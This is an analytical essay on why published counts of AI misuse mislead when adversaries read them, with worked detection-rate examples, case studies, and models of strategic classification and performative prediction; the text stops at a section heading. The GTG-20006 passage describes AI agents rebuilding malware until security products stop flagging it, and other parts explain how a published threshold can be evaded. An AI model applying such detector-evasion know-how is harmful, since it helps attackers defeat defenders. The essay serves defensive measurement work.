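# Measuring AI misuse when adversaries read the measurements

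## What is counted as AI misuse, and who reads the counts

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause or prepare harm. Examples include a fraudster having a chatbot write an email that impersonates a company's chief executive, an intruder having a coding assistant build malicious software, and a propaganda office using AI to run fake social media accounts. AI companies, police, security firms and academics publish figures on the amount of misuse. Some of the people misusing AI read these figures and change their behaviour, so publishing a figure can change what it measures.

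The word "deliberate" rules out accidents. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which sorted 191 cases from media reports, also excludes them, so a chatbot that invents a fact counts as a malfunction. The paper does count attacks on AI systems, such as "jailbreaking" a model so that it drops its safety restrictions, which a person can do without hurting anybody. Some cases were hard to classify under any definition, such as political messages that blur authenticity and deception without clearly breaking a tool's terms of service. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes "distillation" among its seven harm areas. Distillation is roughly the copying of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Another organisation might classify it as theft of trade secrets, so the two could publish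 different totals for identical activity without either making a mistake.

They could also count different units. One scammer might hold twenty accounts, send a hundred thousand emails and appear in three police complaints, and accounts, emails and complaints are all reasonable units.

### A scam email, in numbers

Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails in a month, and 2,000 of them are scams that AI wrote. The prevalence of AI misuse, meaning its share of all activity whether or not anybody notices it, is 2%. The company's detector, which can be a rule, a trained classifier or a person following a procedure, marks 1,500 of the 2,000 scams, so its detection rate (also called sensitivity) is 75%. It also marks 980 of the 98,000 legitimate emails, a false-positive rate of 1%. Because legitimate emails are so much more common than scams, about two in five of the marked emails are innocent.

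Detectors often look for indicators, which are traces that point to AI use or to an adversary. Examples include a web address from an earlier scam, the digital fingerprint of an attached file, or a word that chatbots overuse. An adversary is a person or group that misuses AI and has reason to care how others detect or count it. A scammer who learns that a filter looks for a certain word can delete the word. The scammer can also switch from email to text messages, or from a commercial chatbot to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run in private. Misuse that moves to a place the measurement does not cover is called displacement. It lowers the filter's count even though just as many people lose their savings.

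A detector of AI-written text can't identify misuse on its own, because many honest people use chatbots to write their emails and many scammers still write without them.

### Where the figures come from

Most published figures come from six kinds of evidence. Threat reports are companies' own accounts of misuse they found and stopped. Incident databases are public collections of reported AI harms, mostly from news stories. Harm studies try to estimate the damage AI has added, either as losses or as uplift, which is how much more harm an adversary could do with AI than without it. Some researchers run detectors over large bodies of text or accounts, as a team from the email-security company Barracuda, Columbia University and the University of Chicago did with malicious emails. Analysts monitor criminal forums, where people sell AI tools and argue about whether the tools are any good. Forensic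 investigators examine the software and logs that remain after an attack for signs of AI use.

All six sources have gaps, which differ from source to source. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on the evidence about AI in hacking, rates the AI companies' own usage logs as the clearest source, because a company can read exactly what the attacker asked for. But the logs don't cover models that attackers run on their own machines, and if an attacker splits a job among several companies, each sees only part of it. Forums are full of uninformed opinion and low-quality products, and sophisticated groups rarely trade there. Forensic work depends on the victim investigating, and then on someone working out from the traces left behind whether AI was involved. Private firms also hold most of this material and share it when it suits them.

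The firms share only a selection of cases. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, chosen because the company knew enough about them to classify their techniques.

Incident databases are filtered differently. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, reliance on the press makes the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI organisations. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) uses the AI Incident Database, one of the best-known collections, to verify individual cases but not to measure volume, because entries depend on what its curators include. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI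 systems that act on their own, states that its counts reflect who publishes and do not estimate prevalence.

### The count and the misuse behind it

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, of which 22,364, or about 2.2%, had some reported connection to AI. For business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a chief executive, for example, it was 135 out of 24,768, or about 0.5%. The Barracuda, Columbia and Chicago team estimated that AI had written at least 14% of the business email compromise attempts in its collection as of April 2025. The two numbers need not conflict, because the researchers examined messages that a security company had caught, while the FBI counted complaints from people who had some reason to mention AI, which the victim of a well-written fake email does not have.

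The FBI draws a similar conclusion about investment scams. Victims reported $632 million in AI-related losses, compared with more than $8 billion in losses to investment scams overall, and the bureau takes the difference as evidence that many victims do not realise how much AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the difference does not prove it, because the figures would look the same if most investment scammers used no AI.

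The trouble is that a count has two unknowns behind it:

observed count = true misuse × chance of being seen

or C = N × d for short. (This assumes that somebody has weeded out the false positives. Otherwise they come on top.) The chance of being seen, d, is usually a chain of smaller chances. For the FBI's figures, a victim has to notice the fraud, suspect AI, and file a complaint that mentions it. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement. If one victim in ten suspected AI, d would be 1.5% and every complaint would stand for about 67 cases. If one in three did, every complaint would stand for 20. Nobody knows which is closer. In a threat report the chain is different: the account has to trip a detector, an investigator has to confirm the case, and the company has to decide to publish it.

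Suppose 10,000 accounts on a service are misusing AI in the first year, and the company detects 40% of them. It reports 4,000 and publishes a description of how it found them. A year later there are 12,000 such accounts, but many of their owners have learned what to avoid, and the company detects only 25%. It reports 3,000, a quarter fewer than the year before, although misuse has risen by a fifth.

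The change in the number of accounts depends on the second detection rate. If that rate had stayed at 40%, a count of 3,000 would mean 7,500 accounts, a real fall of a quarter. At 30%, it would mean 10,000 accounts and no change. The count is the same in all three cases, so a reader who sees only the count cannot tell which is true.

Publishing a report can raise or lower either the amount of misuse or the detection rate, d. It may teach adversaries to hide, which lowers d, or teach other companies what to look for, which raises it. It may also deter some people from misuse and give others the idea. Displacement can be counted as a change in either factor. If 2,000 of the original 10,000 accounts move to a private model, misuse on the service falls to 8,000 accounts with detection still at 40%, while total misuse stays at 10,000 accounts with average detection down to 32%. Both descriptions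 give a count of 3,200. Which one is right depends on whether the question is about the service or the world, and published figures don't always make that clear.

Counts also depend on the company's own effort. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, builds an index of incidents partly from company ban totals and warns that firms that invest more in detection find more violations. A rising total may therefore reflect better detection, and Guru and colleagues allow that this could explain part of the increase in risky actors they report.

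### Why more data does not fix it

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, give the closest published version of the identity. They break a raw count into three parts: people's tendency to notice and report incidents (d), the scale on which people use AI, and the frequency of harm per use. The last two multiply to give N, and separating them keeps analysts from mistaking a more popular AI system for a more dangerous one. Because totals are unreliable, they recommend looking at trends, since a stable bias distorts a comparison between two periods less than it distorts either total. If d is 40% in both years, it cancels, and the count changes by the same percentage as misuse. But adversaries who read the first year's report are a good reason to doubt that d will stay the same.

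When adversaries read published misuse counts, the size of the error in later counts depends on what was published earlier, and possibly on any correction too, if that is public. This makes the error harder to deal with than ordinary measurement error. Random error averages out as data accumulate. A constant bias does not, but an analyst can estimate it once and correct for it from then on.

In the example above, suppose the company catches each of the 12,000 accounts independently with a 25% chance. The count of 3,000 would then vary by chance by about 90 either way. An analyst who still believes in the 40% rate divides by 0.4 and estimates 7,500 misusing accounts, give or take about 230. On a service ten times the size, the margin would shrink from about 3% of the estimate to about 1%, but the estimate would still be more than a third too low, so the extra data would make the analyst more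 confident in a wrong answer. A different kind of data would help, such as a random audit, in which reviewers look closely at randomly chosen items, whether or not the detector flagged them.

Economists and psychologists met similar problems in the 1970s. Early research had found what looked like a fairly stable relationship between money and the movement of output and prices, as *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts. After 1971, Britain tried to manage its economy through the money supply, and the attempt went badly. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote about it in a paper best known from its reprint, Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*. Goodhart's law holds that such a regularity breaks down when a government relies on it for control. Goodhart first put the idea to a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple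 covid cock-ups* gives a slightly softer wording, in which the regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it".

In a mid-1970s paper on evaluating social programmes, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law. One of his examples was the police clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to unsolved burglaries, some of which they probably had not committed, and these confessions raised the clearance rate.

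Neither law fits AI misuse exactly. The police wanted a better clearance rate because others judged them by it. Few scammers care how many bans a company reports, but they can use information about how it detected the misuse. Campbell's law applies more directly to the company, if its managers or critics start to judge it by its ban total.

### Who reads the figures

Regulators want to know whether a harm is growing and whether they should act. They may also get figures that nobody else sees. As of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California has a narrower duty for a handful of leading developers, and New York's begins in 2027. None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports, which keeps the details from adversaries. But the two state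 laws cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control over an AI system, so they don't require reports of ordinary scam emails.

Journalists want a number that fits in a headline. The Barracuda, Columbia and Chicago team estimated that AI wrote at least 51% of the spam in its collection. The headline of TechRadar's *Major spam email warning* said "AI now generates almost all of your junk mail", although the article itself reported a majority. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news stories about AI harms. The monitor logged coverage of the study as a separate entry, *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), so a measurement of misuse became an event in another count of misuse. Anyone who cites the study and the monitor's total as separate evidence is counting some of the same thing twice.

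Companies that sell security products want figures that persuade customers to buy. SME Channels' *AI-Powered Phishing and Stealth Email Attacks Surge Globally* reports Barracuda's finding that one in three of 3.1 billion emails in January 2026 was malicious or unwanted. In the same article, a Barracuda director advises organisations to prioritise integrated email security, which Barracuda sells. The finding may be accurate, and few academics could collect that many emails. But a company with a product to sell has less reason to publish figures for a month with few attacks.

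Defenders, the people who protect networks, platforms and bank customers, want to know which web addresses, techniques and kinds of account are involved in misuse. A total is of little use to them. Anthropic hopes that its report will help other developers recognise similar patterns on their own platforms, which a vague report could not do. Adversaries want much the same details, to learn what gets people caught and which services monitor less closely. Some find out for themselves without waiting for a report. Anthropic describes one group, which it links to Russian state espionage, whose AI agents checked whether security products had begun to flag the group's malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until no product flagged it, and only then prepared it for use against victims.

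## How adversaries respond to being measured

An adversary who learns how someone detects or counts misuse can respond in four ways. They can hide by changing whatever gives them away, move elsewhere (displacement), seek exposure if they gain from the attention, or carry on as before.

Hiding and displacement both lower a count of misuse, while seeking exposure raises it, possibly by more than the misuse rises. Readers of a published figure would like to know which is happening, but outsiders can rarely see what adversaries read. There are exceptions. A search company found hackers among its own users, Anthropic could see what a spying group asked its models to do, and thousands of files leaked from a Russian propaganda contractor. AI is central to only one of these cases, but people who misuse AI face much the same choices.

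### Hackers who looked themselves up

Contagious Interview is the security industry's name for a North Korean campaign against job seekers, most of them in cryptocurrency. The attackers invite applicants to take a skills test on a fake recruitment site. The test appears to break, and following the instructions for fixing it installs malicious software. In *Contagious Interview*, Milenkoski, Madabushi and Kinion were able to watch the people behind the campaign read about themselves. Milenkoski works for SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. Madabushi and Kinion work for Validin, which runs a search service where users can check whether anyone has linked a web address to an attack.

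On 11 March 2025 Validin published a blog post about the servers and addresses used by Lazarus, the umbrella name for a set of North Korean hacking groups. Within about 24 hours, people began to open free Validin accounts, nine of them in roughly 15 minutes. The investigators had already found five of the email addresses in code that the hackers had left exposed on their own servers. Validin blocked the accounts almost at once and stopped accepting registrations from Gmail addresses. On 25 March the hackers came back with an address from another provider. In April one of them tried Gmail again, failed, and registered with a different address less than three minutes later. The investigators left one account open to see what its owner wanted.

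Across all the accounts, the hackers made 57 distinct searches. None was for anything in the blog post, which seems only to have told them that Validin existed. Most were for terms from a public list of Lazarus traces kept by an open-source project called Maltrail, and the hackers sometimes looked up a term less than an hour after it appeared there. They searched for one web address about five minutes after somebody first submitted it to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files and links. They also worked as a team. One looked up a site and apparently posted the result in a Slack channel, and four colleagues looked up the same site within a hundred seconds.

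The hackers changed very little after this research. They searched for a page title that several of their fake sites shared, and a few hours later they changed it on one site but left it on the others. Another site went offline a few hours after a search confirmed its link to the campaign. The hackers mostly let internet companies take their sites down, then replaced them. They used Validin to check whether anyone had already flagged a replacement name before they bought it, in one case less than eight minutes before the purchase.

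Milenkoski and colleagues offer several tentative explanations. The campaign was working, and logs from just a few of its servers recorded more than 230 people who engaged with the lures between mid-January and the end of March 2025. The true number is probably much higher. With that many victims, buying a new site may be a better use of time than protecting an old one. The group may also lack a central command to order changes everywhere, or the staff to make them. The North Korean state sets annual earnings quotas for its hacking teams, which makes operatives compete with each other. Someone who manages a few sites therefore has reason to protect those, but little reason to help colleagues protect the rest.

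The single title change fits the competition and weak-command explanations equally well. The registration episode favours the simplest explanation, that the hackers fix what stops them. They switched email providers when Validin refused Gmail addresses, but mostly made no changes when a public list exposed a site that was still bringing in victims.

The case is good evidence that close reading doesn't always lead adversaries to hide, but we can't infer much from it about how often it does, because it involves only readers who were caught. A more careful group could read the same public lists without opening an account anywhere, let alone one under an email address that investigators already had on file.

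When a campaign replaces sites that defenders have taken down, each new site adds to the total, so faster takedowns raise the count even if the campaign stays the same size. If takedowns double from one year to the next, there might be twice as many fake recruiters, or the same recruiters might have had to buy twice as many web addresses.

### When the rebuilding is automatic

The espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 behaved very differently. Its AI agents rebuilt its malicious software whenever a security product flagged it. Anthropic said in its September 2026 report that its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian state hacking operation. The group planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its human members stepped in mostly to refine the agents'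 instructions.

Espionage groups used to build custom tools, use them until defenders learned to recognise them, and then build new ones. A good detector therefore forced the attacker to spend weeks on skilled work. Anthropic argues that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", since an attacker can now replace a tool faster than defenders can learn to spot it. But it qualifies this with "at least in theory", and the case study gives no figures for the time or cost of a rebuild. The case study is solid evidence that one group automated the rebuilding of detected tools, but we can only guess how far the advantage has shifted to attackers.

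An example with invented numbers shows why the cost matters. Suppose a group keeps 100 fake recruitment sites running and loses 30 a month to takedowns. At $15 per replacement, the losses cost it $450 a month. Redesigning all its sites so that the published indicators no longer match them would take $2,000 of skilled work and cut the losses to 10 sites a month, saving $300 a month. The redesign would need almost seven months to pay for itself, and defenders would probably have learned to recognise the new design by then. So the group ignores the indicators and keeps buying sites, much as the North Koreans did.

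Now suppose AI agents can do the redesign for $100. The redesign pays for itself in ten days, and the group can repeat it whenever the indicators change. The monthly takedown count falls from 30 to 10, even though 100 sites are up the whole time.

AI makes both hiding and replacement cheaper, so cheap AI does not always push adversaries towards hiding. Their choice depends on how the two prices compare. GTG-20006 also had its agents register web addresses and set up the servers behind them. If a replacement site costs $1 instead of $15, the $100 redesign saves only $20 a month and takes five months to pay off. The group goes back to buying sites, and the count returns to 30.

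Automated rebuilding would also lower the number of times security products recognise known malicious files and raise the number of distinct malicious files, because every rebuild makes a new one. It would not change the number of organisations attacked. GTG-20006 was trying to hide from security products, but its methods did not hide it from Anthropic, because the agents doing the rebuilding ran on Anthropic's model.

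The group tested its software against the detectors directly, so keeping the details out of a report would not have slowed it much. Publication matters more when adversaries cannot run the detector themselves, as with a company's private method of spotting suspicious accounts.

### A contractor that collected its own press

The Social Design Agency is a Russian firm that runs covert campaigns for the Russian president's office to sway public opinion. Its best-known campaign, Doppelgänger, began in 2022 and copied the websites of news outlets such as *Der Spiegel* and *The Washington Post*, placing one planted story among links to genuine ones. In 2024 an anonymous source gave more than 3,000 of the agency's files to the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the Estonian news site Delfi.

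Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, read the agency's internal documents. In a podcast interview, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024), he describes a spreadsheet listing 163 press reports about the agency's work. In some internal reports, the agency boasted of this exposure before giving any figures for what it had done. The first sentence of a promotional video it made for the president's office mentioned the exposure and the name Doppelgänger, which came from the people who had exposed the campaign. Rid thinks the agency's most important audience was its client, and that Western alarm was its best advertisement to that client.

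The agency also used published measurements to judge its own campaign. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) describes a leaked document that starts from Meta's published figures for misinformation posts in Europe in the first half of 2023: 7.4 million in France, 7 million in Italy, 6.8 million in Germany and 6.1 million in Spain. The agency's staff wanted to know how many of these posts were their own work. Meta hadn't reported this, so they picked one fact-checking organisation in each country, went through everything it had posted from January to September 2023, and worked out the share that concerned the agency's material. They concluded that the campaign was succeeding in France and Germany and recommended putting more effort into Italy and Spain.

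This measurement is weak. Fact-checkers choose claims that seem prominent or harmful, and an organisation especially interested in Russian propaganda will check more of it. The share the staff calculated depends on those choices at least as much as on what people saw on Facebook. Western researchers who estimate the size of an influence operation from fact-checks have the same problem. It is also hard to tell whether the document had any effect, since it is undated and the agency had been buying advertisements aimed at Italy since at least June 2022. Still, it is a rare example of an adversary using two published sources, presumably meant as a defence, to assess its own performance.

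The agency's direct results were more modest than its press file suggested. Bouchaud and colleagues extracted data from 480 leaked screenshots of its Facebook advertising accounts. Between May and July 2022, the advertisements appeared at least 15.2 million times and brought at least 74,000 clicks, at a cost of at least $48,000. A click doesn't mean that anybody believed the article. In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, a Lund University study of the leaked files, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) conclude that some Western analyses overestimated the campaign's impact. They also find that the countermeasures did not have their intended effect, and that the agency exploited them to strengthen its position.

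Unlike most statistical errors, an overestimate here can do harm by becoming partly true. If an exaggerated report helps the agency win its next contract, there will be more propaganda next year. Rid describes this as a feedback loop, but nobody has measured its strength. The files contain plenty of boasting about press coverage, but showing that the Kremlin paid more because of it would take another kind of evidence.

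The agency's boasts also need care. Rid found its record-keeping so shallow that he would not accept its claims of credit as proof that it had acted. A leak can reveal what adversaries hide from outsiders, but the agency wrote these documents to impress a customer. A second leak has the same weakness. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes several dozen files, many without a clear author, that point to the agency and the president's office. One covers an operation in September 2025 in which men left pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris, and it ends with a long list of news articles about the attack. Another lists more than 86 million views for a false story about the Ukrainian president's mother. Analysts would need to find out where that figure came from before putting it in a chart.

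The agency sought exposure, but it also tried to evade detection. In June 2024 its staff complained that political advertising on Facebook had become impossible in Germany, though they saw loopholes in France, Italy and Poland. They discussed other platforms, blander images, and how much politics they could put in an advertisement before it got blocked. Around the same time, researchers noticed that the advertisements had begun to disguise key phrases. Adversaries respond to what they believe about a detector, and those beliefs can be wrong. The staff blamed their troubles on a Facebook ban on political advertising, but Bouchaud and colleagues know of no such ban in those countries.

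The agency also tightened its internal security after the 2024 leak. An official in the president's office demanded to know why anybody had taken notes at closed meetings, and a later message discussed disconnecting the webcams and microphones on office laptops. So the agency wanted newspapers to notice its campaigns, Facebook's filters to miss them, and nobody to see its files. Whether an adversary hides or seeks exposure depends on who is measuring it, so it makes little sense to classify it permanently as one or the other.

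The 2024 leak also shows how the choice of source can affect a count of AI misuse. Rid found one mention of AI in it, a June 2023 note about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make memes and cartoons in the style of painters such as Monet and Kandinsky. The agency might also have used chatbots to write articles, which Rid thinks would be hard to prove or disprove. The US Justice Department's press release about the campaign put much more stress on AI. A researcher who coded the case from the press release could easily record a major AI operation, although the files mention only memes and cartoons. By contrast, the newer leak's plans for 2026 include an AI-driven database aimed at Germany that already had more than 200,000 pages.

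### Fakes by email

The agency collected coverage that other people had decided to write. The operators of Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, go further and send fact-checkers the material. According to *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart et al., 2024), they make a fake, such as a video with the BBC's logo or a photograph of graffiti that nobody painted. They post it on Russian-language Telegram channels, copy it to friendly websites, and spread it through false accounts on X. Then they email newsrooms and fact-checkers, posing as concerned citizens, and ask whether the story is true. The recipient finds the same story in several places and may conclude that it is spreading by itself.

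Atanasova and colleagues collected 221 of these emails from 20 organisations, the oldest from August 2023. On X, the operation approached more than 800 organisations with nearly 2,400 posts, according to *Operation Overload*, a summary by CheckFirst, the Finnish company that co-produced the research. The researchers found 250 articles by fact-checkers and news outlets on a sample of about 50 fakes, or about five per fake.

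Atanasova and colleagues believe the operators wanted to waste fact-checkers' time and also to spread the stories, since even a debunking gives a false claim new readers. As evidence they cite an exchange in which a journalist at the German newsroom CORRECTIV replied to one of the emails, and the sender asked if CORRECTIV's work could be "seen by as many people as possible". The researchers treat this as a plain statement of the goal, but a real concerned citizen might write the same thing, and so might somebody pretending to be one. The evidence of coordination is more convincing. Most of the organisations received identical messages, which arrived from Monday to Friday and stopped for the main Western bank holidays. The motive remains an inference, because nobody has leaked this operation's files.

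Either way, the emails contaminate the data. Suppose a fact-checking organisation can publish 100 checks a month, and normally 10 of them concern AI-generated fakes. An operation sends it a stream of these fakes, and checks on 20 of them replace checks on other subjects. The share of published checks that concern AI fakes triples, from 10% to 30%, although perhaps nobody outside the newsroom would otherwise have seen the new ones. A researcher who uses the organisation's archive to track AI misuse will find a sharp rise. Counting articles makes the distortion worse, because fact-checkers tend to duplicate each other's work, and some Overload stories accumulated dozens of articles.

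Counts of the emails are no easier to interpret. In the autumn of 2024 a follow-up, CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* (2024), reported about 71,000 emails to nearly 250 organisations between January and September of that year. The third edition of CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, from June 2025, recorded more than 700 emails since September 2024, along with nearly 600 distinct fakes, many of them AI-generated. These figures and the earlier count of 221 don't form a trend, because they were collected in different ways. The 221 emails are those that 20 organisations handed over, the 71,000 come from a dataset that CheckFirst obtained later, and the 700 are those the researchers recorded themselves. Per organisation, the second count is about 25 times the first. Some of that difference is real growth, since the emails became more frequent during the Paris Olympics, and some is better access,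 but the totals can't be used to separate the two.

CheckFirst's chief technology officer said that the first, widely distributed report had clearly not discouraged the operators. That seems right, but they would have carried on whether they were pleased with the report or indifferent to it, so we can't infer which they were.

Their effect did shrink in at least one region. *Operation Overload in SEE*, an article about events of 2025 by the Southeast European fact-checking network SEE Check, reports that the emails were still arriving but no longer took up much time. Staff at the Croatian outlet Faktograf had at first taken them for real enquiries. Fact-checkers learned to recognise the messages as they compared notes. A Serbian editor described them as repetitive, always in English and full of words like "scandal" and "shock". The article relies on interviews with three newsrooms, one of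 which said the emails had never disrupted its overall work, so it is hard to say how large the effect was originally.

If the fact-checkers are right, the count of debunkings will fall once newsrooms learn to ignore the emails, because they will publish fewer articles about them even if the operation sends as many fakes as ever. Here the defenders have adapted, and the chance of being seen, d, has dropped for a good reason.

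Better data from social media show a similar pattern. *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), published in July by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London-based research group, covers about 300 of the operation's accounts in the second quarter of that year. X had removed 73% of the sampled posts, up from 20% in the previous quarter, and TikTok and Bluesky had removed more than 90%. Few real people seemed to engage with the remaining posts. ISD can't tell whether the platforms were trying harder or the operation had become so predictable that automatic filters caught it.

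The way ISD found the accounts also biases the 73% removal rate. ISD looked for the operation's usual narratives and for signs such as stolen logos and AI-generated voiceovers. Platforms can look for the same signs, so the posts ISD found were probably easier than average for X to detect. If the operation also produced subtler posts, the sample would miss them and the true removal rate would be lower. However, X may have deleted some posts before ISD saw them, which would make the true rate higher.

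### Working out which way a count will move

Before trusting or publishing a count, it helps to ask who will read it, how soon, how easily they could change their behavior, and whether that would raise or lower the count. For example, a bank might want to publish a monthly count of AI-written scam messages, along with the phrases used to identify them. Scammers could read the list within days and easily drop the phrases, so the count would probably fall whether or not there were fewer scams. If the bank instead counted the accounts that victims paid money into, scammers would have to find new accounts, which is slower and more expensive than rewording messages, so that count should stay reliable for longer.

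The answers can differ between groups of adversaries and between measures, as they did for the Social Design Agency. Errors in opposite directions may also cancel out. A count of 1,000 that has lost 300 cases to hiding and gained 300 from people seeking attention will look right, but it can be badly wrong the next year if only one of those groups changes its behaviour.

The table lists the main patterns, with the cases above as examples. The row on moving applies when the measurement covers only one service.

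| What the adversary does | Who reads, and what | How soon | What a change costs them | Which way the count moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces what it loses (Contagious Interview) | Hackers checking public lists for their own sites | Sometimes in under an hour | Little for a new site, more for a redesign of all of them | Takedowns rise with defenders' effort, even if the campaign stays the same size |
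| Hides automatically (GTG-20006) | AI agents testing tools against security products | As often as the agents check | Probably little per rebuild, once the system exists | Detections of known files fall, and the number of distinct files rises |
| Hides by hand (the Social Design Agency's Facebook advertisements) | Staff who notice which advertisements get through | Probably within weeks | Staff time and a weaker message | Detected advertisements fall |
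| Seeks exposure (the same agency and the press) | A monitoring team that reports to a client | As coverage appears | Nothing, and coverage may help to win funding | Press reports and estimates of impact rise |
| Supplies the data (Operation Overload) | Operators who write to fact-checkers | No reading needed | A fake and an email | Debunkings rise, then fall as fact-checkers learn to ignore the emails |
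| Moves elsewhere | Anybody who learns that a service is watching | Depends on the alternatives | The effort of switching, and perhaps a worse tool | Falls on the service, while total misuse may not change |
| Does nothing | Nobody, or people with no reason to change | Never | Nothing | Follows the true amount of misuse, if detection stays the same |

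## A model of how adversaries react to a published detector

The hackers and propagandists in the last section weighed the drawbacks of a change against its benefits. Computer scientists model that comparison as strategic classification, a name taken from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The paper opens with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might favour applicants whose parents own a lot of them. But books are cheap, and parents who know about the rule can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

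The model is a game with two moves. First, a company publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Then each person, knowing the rule, can change what the company sees. People do this if acceptance is worth more to them than the effort or money it takes, and they use no more of either than necessary. The company wants its decisions to match what people were like before they changed anything, so it should choose the rule that does this best after everybody has reacted.

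### A threshold at 50

Suppose a company scores accounts for how suspicious they look and flags every account above 50. It has 600 abusive accounts, with scores spread evenly from 40 to 100, or ten per point. The company catches 500 of them and misses the 100 that score between 40 and 50.

Now the company publishes the threshold. Lowering a score by one point takes an account's owner 1 unit of effort, perhaps time spent rewording messages, and being flagged is as bad for the owner as 20 units of effort. The owner of an account at 65 spends 15 units to get down to 50 and avoid the flag. At 75 the same move would take 25 units, so that owner does nothing. The 200 accounts between 50 and 70 escape flagging, and the company catches 300. The detection rate has fallen from 83% to 50%, but the same 600 accounts are still abusing the service.

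Owners can afford to move 20 points because that is the cost of a flag divided by the cost of a point. If the company scores things that are harder to disguise, so that a point costs 2, only 100 accounts escape. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message with a link to malicious software, which the spammer can't remove without defeating the purpose of the message. A harsher penalty has the opposite effect. If a flag costs 40, owners will pay to move 40 points, and the company catches only 100 accounts. (The model takes the number of abusers as given. In reality a harsher penalty might drive some of them out.)

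The company could also lower the threshold to 30. Only accounts that score 50 or less can then escape, so the company catches the original 500 again. Shifting the threshold is close to the general solution. Hardt and colleagues mostly study "separable" costs, where, roughly, each profile is assigned a number and the cost of switching profiles is the difference between the old number and the new one. As *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) notes, the best rule in that case is always a threshold.

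The effect of the shift depends on how ordinary users react. Suppose 900 of them score between 30 and 50, and another 100 score above 50. In the model, ordinary users also read the rule, so the 900 spend an average of 10 each to lower their scores to 30, and the company makes the same decisions as before publication. But few ordinary users study detection rules. If none of them reacts, the company flags 1,000 ordinary users to catch 500 abusive ones, so two flags in three are wrong, up from one in six before publication.

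Hardt and colleagues tried their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when they had misjudged the spammers' costs and there was only a little gaming. The spammers' reactions came from the model, though, so the test shows that the method tolerates some wrong assumptions about costs, but not whether real spammers behave this way.

If an owner lowers a score from 65 to 50 by rewording messages, the harm is unchanged, but if the owner has to send fewer scams to do it, publishing the threshold has done some good. Strategic classification assumes that these changes are only disguise, and researchers separately study changes that really improve the person.

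### Retraining on data that the detector has changed

Companies usually keep updating their detectors, retraining them on recent data that contain people's reactions to the previous version. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives a theory of this process that includes strategic classification as a special case. A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

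In ordinary machine learning there is one distribution of data, and the best model is the one that makes the smallest errors on it. Here each model produces its own distribution, so "best" can mean two things:

- A **stable point** is a model that does best on the data it produces itself. Retraining just gives the same model back.
- An **optimal point** is the model that does best when each candidate is judged on the data that it would produce.

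Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining settles on a single stable point if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity, ε, is how far the data shift when the model changes by a given amount. The loss is the penalty for errors that training tries to minimise. γ measures how steeply the loss climbs as the model moves away from the best one, and β limits how abruptly the direction of training can change when the model or the data change a little. Each retraining moves the model at most εβ/γ times as far as the one before. If that ratio is a half, a move of 8 points is followed by one of at most 4, then at most 2, with later moves shrinking toward zero.

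When the ratio reaches 1, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 if the model predicts a half or more, and 1 if it predicts less, so retraining makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A better procedure may not help much. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), finding even an approximate stable point when the ratio is just above 1 can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player in a game wants to abandon. Nobody knows an efficient general method for computing one.

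The more easily adversaries can adapt, the higher ε is. In a simulation of loan applicants by Perdomo and colleagues, for example, ε depends on how easily applicants can change their details. GTG-20006 had AI agents rebuild whatever a security product flagged. Adversaries who do this raise ε towards the range where retraining is not guaranteed to settle.

### When only some adversaries read

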